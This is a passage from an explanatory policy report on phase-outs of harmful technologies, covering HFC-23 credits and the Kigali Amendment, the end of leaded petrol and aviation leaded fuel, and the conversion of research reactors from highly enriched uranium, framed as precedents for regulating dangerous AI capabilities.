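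A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, and 3 per cent as much HFC-23 as waste, would earn 3.51 million credits by burning those 300 tonnes of HFC-23. According to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*, destruction cost about 22 cents a credit, and a credit could bring as much as $16. The plant would spend about $770,000 and could take in up to $56 million. It would earn more if it ran its process badly and made more waste, and more again if it made unneeded HCFC-22, a chemical that the ozone treaty was trying to phase out. A campaigner quoted in Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* (2011) said that Indian producers had reported twice as much revenue from the credits as from the refrigerant.

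*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) used plants' monitoring data to check whether the plants responded to the incentive. They made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it, and the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Two Russian plants under a sister scheme sharply increased their output of waste gas once crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

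Munnings and colleagues accept that plants gamed the rules but dispute the usual conclusion. The CDM set its baselines cautiously, so plants also destroyed a good deal of HFC-23 without earning credits for it. Across 12 projects in China and Mexico, they judged that this uncredited destruction probably came close to cancelling out the undeserved credits. Their result depends on estimates of what the plants would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe. Even on their account, buyers paid enormous sums for HFC-23 destruction that cost very little to carry out.

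In November 2011 the CDM's board cut the credits by two-thirds. The campaign group EIA still thought the reduced credits too generous in *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011). The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013. An official of China's CDM fund had warned that the big producers would "stop incinerating the gases" without the credits, according to Climate Control News' *China threatens to vent*.

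China and India then brought in national programmes to destroy HFC-23. China reported destroying 45 per cent of its HFC-23 in 2015 and 99.8 per cent in 2018. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that global emissions should have dropped by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, but measurements of the air showed that they had risen.

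The gap between reported and measured emissions has persisted. From 1995 to 2014 it averaged only 700 tonnes a year, according to *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). It widened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within five years. For 2024, governments reported about 1,000 tonnes of by-product emissions. Other known sources might bring the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, according to *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) by TEAP, the treaty's technology panel, but atmospheric measurements indicated about 14,000 tonnes. At a GWP of 14,800, those 14,000 tonnes cause as much warming as about 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

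Measurements from a station in South Korea put the emissions of eastern China alone at 5,600 tonnes in 2023, when China reported 900 for the whole country. That explains about 40 per cent of the gap. Scientists cannot place most of the rest, because no station is close enough to the plants in Russia or India to check them. Montzka and colleagues do not claim to know the cause and allow for an unknown source. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) found in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* that the other possible causes explain only a small part of the gap, so they suspect that plants destroy less than they report. The timing fits that suspicion, because reported and measured emissions matched while someone was paying for each tonne destroyed and verifying that it had been burned.

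### Why the correction took until 2016

In 2008, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was among the first to propose bringing HFCs under the ozone treaty, as Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026) recall in *10 Years After Kigali*. Micronesia and Mauritius formally proposed it in 2009, and the negotiations took seven years.

One obstacle was that HFCs were already covered by the UN climate convention, whose officials objected to the ozone negotiators taking over one of their gases. But the climate treaties were badly suited to controlling HFCs. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions, and only those of rich countries, whereas nearly all the growth was going to be in developing ones. Velders and colleagues pointed out that controlling production requires monitoring a few chemical companies instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators and air conditioners.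 The Montreal Protocol controlled production, but it was a treaty about ozone, so supporters of adding HFCs had to find a legal basis in its parent agreement, the Vienna Convention, which also covers changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

The parties had meanwhile made the problem bigger by bringing forward the phase-out of HCFCs in 2007. They agreed to promote replacements that were less harmful to the climate but did not require their use, so for most users the earlier deadline meant an earlier move to HFCs. By 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

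Developing countries also complained, reasonably, that rich countries were asking them to plan for replacing HFCs while many of them were still replacing HCFCs. The alternatives to HFCs had drawbacks too. Hydrocarbons such as propane are flammable, which is a minor risk in a household refrigerator but a larger one in equipment that holds several kilograms.

### The Kigali Amendment

On 15 October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFC production and consumption in steps. Each country weights its HFCs by global warming potential, just as it weights CFCs by ozone damage, and must keep the total under a falling percentage of its baseline.

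| Countries | Baseline years | Limit, as a percentage of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–2013 | 90 from 2019, 60 from 2024, 30 from 2029, 20 from 2034, 15 from 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 100 from 2024, 90 from 2029, 70 from 2035, 50 from 2040, 20 from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 100 from 2028, 90 from 2032, 80 from 2037, 70 from 2042, 15 from 2047 |

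The baselines also include part of each country's old HCFC allowance (15 per cent for most rich countries, 65 per cent for developing ones), which leaves room for users who have yet to switch. The developing countries' baseline years were still in the future in 2016, so their governments had some reason to let HFC use rise first. The parties can exempt particular uses, and very hot countries can get extra time for some equipment. The amendment also requires HCFC and HFC makers to destroy their HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". A ban on HFC trade with countries outside the amendment starts only in 2033, whereas the equivalent ban on CFC imports took effect in 1990, little more than two years after governments signed the original treaty.

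The amendment is a phase-down, since none of its limits reaches zero. The Ozone Secretariat's anniversary note says that it will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, lowering warming by 0.1 °C at mid-century and by up to 0.5 °C in 2100. An industry web page, also called *Kigali Amendment*, cites the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, which expected HFCs to add 0.04 °C in 2100 with the amendment and 0.3 to 0.5 °C without it. The larger figure assumes that nobody would have restricted HFCs for the rest of the century, but the European Union had already passed laws against them, so the amendment is not responsible for all of the difference.

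By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine were among those that had not. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Emissions will take longer to fall, because the gas already inside equipment leaks out over years or decades. Some uses, including fire suppression in aircraft, still lack a good replacement.

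Funding is the treaty's weak point. Its experts estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica reported during the talks. The parties settled on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 41 to 57 per cent of the estimate, for the same years in which most developing countries must finish phasing out HCFCs and make their first HFC cut.

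### Mexichem v. EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to move firms off HFCs but found that it had no power over those that had already switched from ozone-depleting substances. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, makes it unlawful to replace an ozone-depleting substance with a substitute that the EPA considers harmful if a safer one is available. The EPA lists acceptable and prohibited substitutes for each use. In the 1990s it listed HFC-134a as acceptable for uses including car air conditioners. In 2015, with better options on the market, it prohibited HFC-134a and several other HFCs for certain uses. The ban covered HFC-134a in new cars from the 2021 model year.

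Two manufacturers of HFC-134a, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, sued the EPA. The case, *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017), depended on the meaning of "replace". The EPA argued that a car maker replaces CFCs every time it fills a new air conditioner with another refrigerant, so the agency can change which substitutes it allows. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, two to one. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that a firm that gave up CFCs in 1994 had finished replacing them, and since HFCs do not deplete ozone, the law on ozone gave the EPA no authority to make it switch again. In dissent, Judge Robert Wilkins thought "replace" could have the meaning the EPA gave it and that the court should have deferred to the agency.

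The ruling let firms that had switched to HFCs early keep using them, while the EPA could still stop firms that used ozone-depleting chemicals from making the same switch. The court accepted that the EPA had good reasons for calling the HFCs harmful, and left open whether the agency could withdraw an old approval by showing that it was a mistake from the start. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

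Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business, sided with the EPA. Both had invested in the next generation of refrigerants and wanted customers for them, much as DuPont had wanted customers for its CFC substitutes in 1986. With industry support, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020, and President Trump signed it. The act orders the EPA to cut HFC production and consumption to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2036, the same end point as Kigali, by issuing a shrinking number of allowances. It also lets the EPA restrict HFCs sector by sector, whether or not a firm ever used CFCs, which is the power the court had found it lacked. For five years the act guaranteed allowances for six uses in which HFCs would be hard to replace, such as asthma inhalers. The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

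A law that approves substitutes needs a way to withdraw the approval. The EPA believed for more than 20 years that it had this power, but got it only after a lawsuit and a new act of Congress.

### Hydrofluoroolefins and trifluoroacetic acid

In 2006 the European Union decided to phase HFC-134a out of new cars between 2011 and 2017 and set a maximum GWP of 150 for its replacement. Honeywell and DuPont responded with HFO-1234yf, which belongs to the next generation of refrigerants, the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs). HFO molecules have a double bond between two carbon atoms, which makes them break down easily. HFO-1234yf lasts less than two weeks in the air, compared with about 14 years for HFC-134a, and its GWP is about 1. Replacing a tonne of HFC-134a with it cuts the direct warming by more than 99.9 per cent.

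The refrigerant is mildly flammable. In 2012 the German car maker Daimler reported that the refrigerant had caught fire in its crash tests, and for a time refused to use it. European Commission scientists later found no serious safety risk, and the refrigerant became standard.

The longer dispute is about the trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) that HFO-1234yf leaves behind. In the air, almost all of the refrigerant turns into TFA, which rain washes into rivers, soil and groundwater. The two molecules weigh the same, so a tonne of HFO-1234yf yields about a tonne of TFA. Only 7 to 20 per cent of HFC-134a molecules become TFA, so a tonne of that gas yields between 0.08 and 0.22 tonnes. Switching from HFC-134a to HFO-1234yf therefore multiplies the TFA from each tonne by between about 4 and 13. No known natural process breaks TFA down to any significant extent, and ordinary water treatment does not remove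 it.

The Montreal Protocol's Environmental Effects Assessment Panel has repeatedly judged the risk from TFA to people and ecosystems to be minimal, because TFA is not very toxic and the amounts are far below those that cause harm in tests. Arp and colleagues (2024), in *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid*, reply that a low concentration is not reassuring when it keeps rising and nobody can bring it down. If a harmful effect were discovered later, stopping emissions would prevent further increases but would not lower the concentration.

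Toxicologists also disagree about the safe level. Germany's environment agency set a health-based guide value of 60 micrograms per litre of drinking water, while the Dutch public health institute uses 2.2, about 27 times stricter. TFA is the smallest member of the PFAS group, the "forever chemicals", and the Dutch scientists assumed that it harms the liver as its better-studied relatives do, but much more weakly. In 2025 Germany proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, after a study in which exposed rabbits had young with malformed eyes. The doses were many thousands of times higher than anyone gets from drinking water, so the study is better evidence that TFA can cause harm than that it does so at current exposures.

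Some refrigerants, pesticides and medicines break down into TFA, and scientists disagree about how much comes from each. Five European countries have proposed restricting PFAS as a class, under a definition that covers both HFO-1234yf and HFC-134a. The EPA's working definition leaves out both, so the same refrigerant could be the recommended substitute in one market and a restricted chemical in another.

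A smaller problem is that some HFOs partly break down into HFC-23 in the air. TEAP puts the amount from all such gases at under about 200 tonnes a year, far less than the 14,000 tonnes measured, but Adam and colleagues note that it should grow as HFOs spread.

Hydrocarbons, ammonia and carbon dioxide produce no TFA and barely warm the climate. In 2009 Velders and colleagues described them as suitable for small appliances and for large industrial plants with trained staff. They are harder to use in equipment between these sizes, such as home air conditioners that need a large charge of refrigerant, where a propane leak could start a fire.

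## Leaded petrol

An engine gets more power from petrol by squeezing the fuel harder before burning it. Under too much pressure, some of the fuel burns too early, causing a rattling noise called knock. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped knock. Thomas Midgley, who led them, later identified CFCs as refrigerants. Treating a gallon took a penny's worth of the additive, and Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that Midgley estimated it could earn about $36 million a year.

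### The alternatives of the 1920s

GM already knew of other ways to stop knock. In July 1918, Midgley's laboratory, the US Army and the Bureau of Mines reported that ethyl alcohol, benzene and a cyclohexane did not knock, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent alcohol performed as well as leaded petrol. Sun Oil and Arco sold high-octane blends without lead, and refiners were learning to raise octane by cracking heavy oil molecules with heat.

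In October 1924, workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became delusional and violent, and at least five died. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. GM, Standard Oil and DuPont, the partners behind the additive, replied that there was no substitute. Midgley called it "the only material available" in April 1925, although he had written three years earlier that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock. Later in 1925, Standard Oil privately told GM that its benzene blend was as good as leaded petrol or better, and too well established around Washington to displace. A government committee found "no good grounds" for a ban in 1926 and asked for research into less poisonous additives, but nobody did it.

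Kovarik's documents show that the companies misled the government, but they don't show that the alternatives could have matched lead on price. Smil points out that chemists had no cheap way to make alcohol from wood or straw, so most alcohol came from food crops. A gallon of petrol needed only a few grams of lead. From 1930 to 1976, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

### The catalytic converter

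The rule that did most to remove lead from petrol was aimed at other pollutants. In 1970 Congress required limits on emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel that cars then on sale could not meet, a clear case of technology forcing. Carmakers met the limits with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the catalyst, so a car with a converter needs unleaded petrol.

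From July 1974, the EPA required all but the smallest retailers to sell unleaded petrol. Catalytic converters became mandatory with the 1975 models, and cars that had them needed filler inlets that accepted only an unleaded nozzle. Leaded petrol was still legal and cheaper, but drivers who replaced an old car were supposed to stop buying it. Unleaded petrol, one of the precedents in the MAGIC proposal, replaced leaded largely because new cars could not safely use anything else.

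*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes only about 36 per cent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988 to limits on refineries, and most of the rest to the replacement of old cars. The limits did speed up the fall. By 1981, lead use was as low as car replacement alone would have made it in about 1987.

Some drivers went back to leaded petrol, which cost about seven cents a gallon less at the pump. The EPA (1985) found that 16 per cent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. This damaged their catalytic converters and kept lead use high. In 1982 the agency had expected refiners to use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988, but by 1985 it had raised that forecast to 35.7 billion.

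### The phase-down, 1979–1996

The EPA also limited how much lead refineries could use. It planned to start in 1975 but postponed the limits until 1979. Newell and Rogers give the full schedule.

| From | Limit for large refineries (grams of lead per gallon) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, averaged over all petrol | 0.8 for the first year if unleaded output rose enough; up to 2.65 for small refineries |
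| November 1982 | 1.1, averaged over leaded petrol only | Refineries may trade credits |
| July 1983 | 1.1 | The same limit for the smallest refineries |
| January 1985 | 1.1 | Refineries may save credits for later |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | |
| January 1988 | 0.1 | No more trading or use of saved credits |
| January 1996 | 0 | Ban on lead in road fuel |

The 1982 limit was stricter than the 1979 one, although it looks looser. The 1979 rule averaged lead across all of a refinery's petrol, so a refinery that made half its petrol unleaded could put 1.0 gram in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5. If three-quarters was unleaded, it could put in 2.0 grams. The EPA designed the rule this way to encourage refiners to make unleaded petrol, but the rule became weaker as they made more of it.

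In 1981 the Reagan administration set out to relax the limits on lead, as small refiners and the makers of the additive wanted, but it later adopted the stricter rule. New medical evidence had made relaxing the limits hard to defend, and many large refiners had changed sides. Loeb writes in *Leading the Charge* that many of them had opposed any regulation of lead since the 1920s. By 1982 several had already paid for equipment that replaced lead, and they wanted competitors to bear the same cost. DuPont had a similar motive when it began to support limits on CFCs.

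The EPA limited lead to 0.1 gram per gallon instead of banning it, because lead left a coating that protected the valve seats of older engines. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency concluded that these engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon. The agency had estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, but it chose not to risk damaging the engines. By the time of the 1996 ban, almost no lead was left in road fuel.

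### Two refineries trading lead

Small refineries, about 60 per cent of the total under the 1979 definition, often lacked the equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. Credit trading let them adjust more slowly while others moved faster. A refinery met the limit if

lead used + credits sold − credits bought ≤ limit × gallons of leaded petrol made

where one credit stands for one gram of lead. Suppose that two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in the third quarter of 1985, when the limit is 0.5 grams. Each may use 50 million grams.

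| | Refinery A (modern) | Refinery B (old) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing a gram of lead | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Lead used | 30 million grams | 70 million grams |
| Credits | sells 20 million | buys 20 million |

The removal costs are invented, but credits did sell for between two and five cents a gram then. At three cents, A spends $200,000 to remove the extra 20 million grams and receives $600,000. B pays $600,000 and avoids spending $1 million. Each gains $400,000, and together they use the same 100 million grams as they would without the trade.

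Refinery A could also have saved its credits. In 1986, when the limit was 0.1 grams per gallon, 20 million credits would have let it make 100 million gallons at 0.3 grams, giving it three more months to install equipment. Refineries saved 10.6 billion grams' worth of credits in 1985, more than the EPA had predicted. By mid-1987, traded credits covered more than half of the lead in use. Newell and Rogers judge that trading and saving credits cut refiners' costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

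The scheme was also easy to abuse. The limit was a ratio of lead to petrol, so anyone could earn credits by adding gallons without adding lead. Some service stations did this by mixing alcohol into leaded petrol they had bought. At a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon, 90 gallons of leaded petrol and 10 of alcohol contained 99 grams of lead but had an allowance of 110, so the station had 11 credits to sell. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and twice as many a year later, alongside about 250 ordinary refineries. Blending was legal and cut lead cheaply, but errors in the blenders' reports jammed the EPA's computer system. Other firms claimed credits for petrol they had never made, and buyers resold some of these false credits several times before inspectors noticed. After the agency began to audit suspect firms, it proposed $54 million in penalties in 1987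 alone.

### Blood lead, and what the rules cost

Between 1976 and 1980, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, or 37 per cent, according to national health survey data that Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983. They thought the most likely cause was the fall in petrol lead. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence* credits the EPA's regulations, but the limits on refineries began only in October 1979, so most of the fall came while the main rule in force was the one that moved new cars to unleaded petrol.

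In 1985 the EPA compared the costs and benefits of cutting the limit from 1.1 to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. It expected refiners to spend an extra $608 million in 1986, in 1983 dollars. It expected vehicle owners to save $1.1 billion on maintenance and fuel, partly because lead corrodes exhausts and spark plugs. These savings would exceed the refiners' costs even without counting the health benefits.

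The agency expected 171,000 fewer children to have more than 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. It valued each case avoided at $900 for medical care and $2,600 for remedial teaching, or about $600 million in total. The estimate left out lost earnings and any harm to children at lower blood lead levels.

The largest benefit, $5.9 billion, came from preventing heart attacks, strokes and deaths among middle-aged men with high blood pressure. The evidence for this benefit was new, and the EPA was still asking for comments on it when it announced the rule. Total benefits were about 13 times the cost including it and about three times the cost excluding it, so the case for the rule did not depend on the disputed figure.

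### MTBE and aromatics

Refiners had to replace the octane that lead had supplied. In the final phase-down, changes to refining provided about two-thirds of it, and additives provided the rest. The main additive was methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which reached the market in 1979.

Some of the refining changes increased the share of aromatics, ring-shaped molecules such as benzene, which causes leukaemia. A working converter destroys most of the benzene in exhaust, so the risk is greatest where old cars without converters burn petrol rich in aromatics. In 1990 Congress required cleaner petrol in American cities with bad smog, and this petrol had to contain 2 per cent oxygen by weight. The additive MTBE contains oxygen and also let refiners use fewer aromatics. The Congressional Research Service (2005) calculates that a refiner needed 11 per cent MTBE by volume to meet the oxygen requirement.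 In 1999, 87 per cent of the cleaner petrol contained MTBE.

MTBE dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly. It leaked from underground tanks into groundwater, where people could taste and smell it at very low levels. Santa Monica closed wells and bought water from another supplier. South Lake Tahoe's water utility closed eight of its 34 wells, and four more as a precaution. An expert panel reported in EPA's *Achieving Clean Air and Clean Water* (1999) that 5 to 10 per cent of community water supplies in the areas of heaviest use had detectable MTBE, with about 1 per cent above 20 parts per billion. Most detections were well below the levels that worry health officials, but the panel recommended a large cut in MTBE use and an end to the oxygen requirement.

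In 2005 Congress dropped the requirement and ordered refiners to use renewable fuel. Refiners replaced MTBE with ethanol, the alcohol that GM had studied before it chose lead. According to EPA's *Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether (MTBE)*, tests of 195 private wells in New Hampshire found MTBE in 26.7 per cent of them in 2005 and 10.3 per cent ten years later.

MTBE was a regrettable substitution, though a far smaller hazard than lead. The replacement of lead is only partly to blame for MTBE's use, because the 1990 clean-air rule caused most of the later growth.

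### The countries that switched last

Europe had banned leaded petrol by 2000, but 117 countries still used it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes the campaign's help with refinery upgrades and the resistance it met from oil dealers and lead producers. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006. Algeria stopped sales in July 2021, 25 years after the American ban and a century after GM discovered that lead reduced engine knock.

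UNEP estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* attributes the dollar figure to a 2010 study, so the figure is a projection, not a measurement of savings after 2021.

### Piston aircraft

The American ban covered only road vehicles. Small aircraft with piston engines still burn a leaded petrol called 100LL. About 175,000 such aircraft are active in the United States, and they used some 180 million gallons in 2023, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). The FAA concludes that no unleaded fuel can both match 100LL's specification and suit every engine, so any replacement will require changes to the aircraft, even if only a new label and paperwork.

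In 2022 the FAA approved an unleaded 100-octane fuel, G100UL, for every spark-ignition piston engine in its database, but in 2026 it was on sale at four airports. Earthjustice's *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) objects that aircraft are still allowed to burn leaded fuel although approved alternatives exist for nearly all of them. In *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, the pilot Stathis Papaefstathiou (2026) writes that "nobody was paid to think in decades" and blames short-term incentives.

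Practical problems have also slowed uptake. The aircraft maker Cirrus has warned that G100UL can degrade the sealant in fuel tanks, and a mechanic's tests suggested that it can damage paint and rubber seals. The FAA says the causes are hard to establish. Two rival fuels are still going through approval. Pilots can mix each of the three with 100LL, but no maker supports mixing its fuel with a competitor's, and many airports can store only one kind of aviation petrol.

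Pilots may not choose unleaded fuel even where it is available. Walsh (2026), in *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*, reports that one airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering unleaded. Piston aircraft have no catalytic converters to protect, so their owners lack the reason that led car drivers to switch to unleaded petrol.

In 1974 the EPA made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel, but in 2024 Congress required airports to keep selling 100LL, a leaded aviation fuel, until a suitable replacement arrives or the end of 2030, whichever comes first. In Alaska, where many communities depend on small aircraft, the date is 2032. Congress also set a goal of ending leaded aviation fuel by those dates, but no rule yet enforces it. The FAA accepts that only federal regulation will end the use of 100LL, and it expects to begin proposing the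 rules in a phase that ends in mid-to-late 2028. *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy administrator has called the schedule aggressive.

Only one company sells tetraethyl lead to the American market, and it has said that it will eventually stop production, so supply may run out before the rules are in place.

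## Research reactors without bomb-usable uranium

Reactor fuel is the historical case closest to a dangerous AI capability, because the main danger is that someone will deliberately make a weapon from it. CFCs and leaded petrol, by contrast, were useful products that harmed people as a side effect. From the late 1950s, universities and laboratories in many countries ran small reactors on weapons-grade uranium. More than a hundred of these reactors have since switched to a less dangerous fuel or closed.

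Research reactors produce neutrons, not electricity. Scientists use the neutrons to study materials, and manufacturers use them to make medical isotopes and treat silicon for electronics. The neutrons come from splitting atoms of uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5 per cent for most power stations and usually to more than 90 per cent for weapons.

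### Why the line is at 20 per cent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, classes uranium with 20 per cent or more uranium-235 as highly enriched (HEU) and anything below that as low-enriched (LEU). It treats HEU as directly usable in a weapon and LEU as needing more processing first. As Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the agency plans its inspections to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU or 75 kilograms in LEU. Those amounts correspond to about 27 kilograms of uranium at 93 per cent enrichment and 380 kilograms at 19.75 per cent, the usual level for converted research reactors.

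The limit that defines low-enriched uranium dates from Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower administration's offer of nuclear technology to other countries. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, head of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. The government had decided to export only fuel "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined weapons grade. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory had indicated that uranium enriched to 10 per cent was unsuitable for any practical weapon, and Hafstad considered it "safe in any quantity".

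He thought, however, that a bomb could in theory be made from 20 per cent uranium, though this would "require the utmost ingenuity". He recommended allowing exports up to 20 per cent because the limit would reduce the reactors' performance only slightly, on the further condition that no country hold more than 31 kilograms of uranium at that level.

The second condition did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American firms sold bigger ones that each held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, so refuelling a single reactor could break the limit. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit too and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. Most of the reactors it had already supplied then switched from LEU to HEU, which was more dangerous but performed better. Exports reached almost 2.7 tonnes in 1967 and nearly 18 tonnes in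 total by 1978.

When governments began to reverse this, they aimed for just under 20 per cent enrichment rather than Hafstad's 10. They did so partly for performance and partly because of plutonium, another bomb material, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Much less enriched fuel would be less useful to a bomb-maker when fresh but would contain more plutonium when spent. Glaser (2005), in *About the Enrichment Limit for Research Reactor Conversion*, therefore assesses all the nuclear material involved in running a reactor and presents just under 20 per cent as the level that minimises the overall risk.

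### Making room for the uranium

A reactor that moves from 93 to 19.75 per cent enrichment needs 93 ÷ 19.75 = 4.7 times as much uranium to hold the same amount of uranium-235. In practice it needs more, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and the reactor needs extra uranium-235 to compensate. Hafstad put the extra uranium-235 at 20 to 25 per cent. The table applies the higher figure to an imaginary reactor that holds 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

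| | 93 per cent fuel | 19.75 per cent fuel, same uranium-235 | 19.75 per cent fuel, 25 per cent more uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 10 kg | 10 kg | 12.5 kg |
| Uranium-238 | 0.8 kg | 40.6 kg | 50.8 kg |
| Total uranium | 10.8 kg | 50.6 kg | 63.3 kg |
| Compared with 93 per cent fuel | 1 | 4.7 | 5.9 |

All this uranium has to fit into roughly the same space, because a larger core would mean rebuilding part of the reactor and would spread out the neutrons that experimenters want concentrated. The fuel therefore has to be denser. Research reactor fuel usually consists of thin plates in which grains of a uranium compound sit in aluminium, with more aluminium as a casing. Engineers can pack in more grains or choose a compound that contains more uranium, such as uranium silicide. They can also replace the grains and the aluminium between them with a solid layer of uranium metal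 containing 10 per cent molybdenum, known as monolithic fuel.

### The Schumer Amendment

In 1978 the United States set up the Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors programme to develop denser fuels. Stopping exports of highly enriched uranium at once would have forced reactors with no alternative to close or find another seller. In 1992 Congress instead made the exports conditional through the Schumer Amendment.

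The *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992*, as published by Argonne National Laboratory, let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) license the export of HEU to a foreign research reactor only if no fuel enriched below 20 per cent could yet work in that reactor, the operator promised to switch as soon as such a fuel could be used, and the US government was actively developing one.

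Congress also specified that a fuel "can be used" only if the American programme has qualified it, meaning tested and approved it for use. The "large majority" of the reactor's experiments and isotope production must also be able to continue "without a large percentage increase" in running costs. An operator could not refuse to convert because the new fuel was slightly worse, but did not have to accept one that would make the reactor much less useful or much more expensive to run. The table shows how the conditions work together.

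| Situation | Can the NRC license the export? |
|---|---|
| No suitable fuel exists, the US is developing one, and the operator has promised to switch | Yes |
| The same, but the operator will not promise | No |
| No suitable fuel exists, and the US has stopped working on one | No |
| A qualified fuel exists but would rule out many of the reactor's experiments | Yes, if the operator has promised to switch and the US is developing a better fuel |
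| A qualified fuel exists and would do most of the work at a similar cost | No |

An essential-use exemption usually lasts until somebody reviews it, but this permission ends once a working substitute exists, and the operator has agreed in advance to switch. The EPA had no such commitment from the firms that had already moved to HFCs. The condition on American research is more unusual because it restricts the exporter as well as the customer. If the government stopped paying for research on new fuels, it would also have to stop selling the old one.

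The rule has weaknesses. An operator that preferred HEU would benefit most if the research continued indefinitely without succeeding. "Large majority" and "large percentage" are open to argument. The rule also covers only American exports. Shortly before 2018, Physics Today reported that the Belgian reactor BR2 and a neutron source in France were the only reactors outside the United States still running on American HEU. Germany's newest research reactor was also running on HEU, so that fuel must have come from another source, and the amendment gave the American government no control over it.

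### Medical isotopes

The 1992 law also covered the "targets" that producers put into reactors to make medical isotopes. The most important of these isotopes is molybdenum-99, which hospitals depend on for diagnostic scans. Producers make it by splitting uranium-235 in the target and extracting the molybdenum, and many used HEU targets.

Some members of Congress feared that the export rule would interrupt the supply of isotopes to patients. In a Senate debate recorded as *Energy Policy Act of 2005*, Richard Burr (2005) opposed an amendment, also by Schumer, arguing that American health should come first. He said that the bill already provided for a move towards LEU. The export rule, in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2160d*, now begins with an exception covering isotope production that was not in the 1992 text.

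The exception may have slowed the conversion of isotope production but did not stop it. Physics Today counted only one converted molybdenum-99 facility worldwide and noted that Canada's National Research Universal reactor, which used American HEU to make the isotope, would close in March 2018. A later count in *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*, from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), includes five isotope facilities. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the conversion programme and the nuclear weapons stockpile.

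### How many reactors have changed

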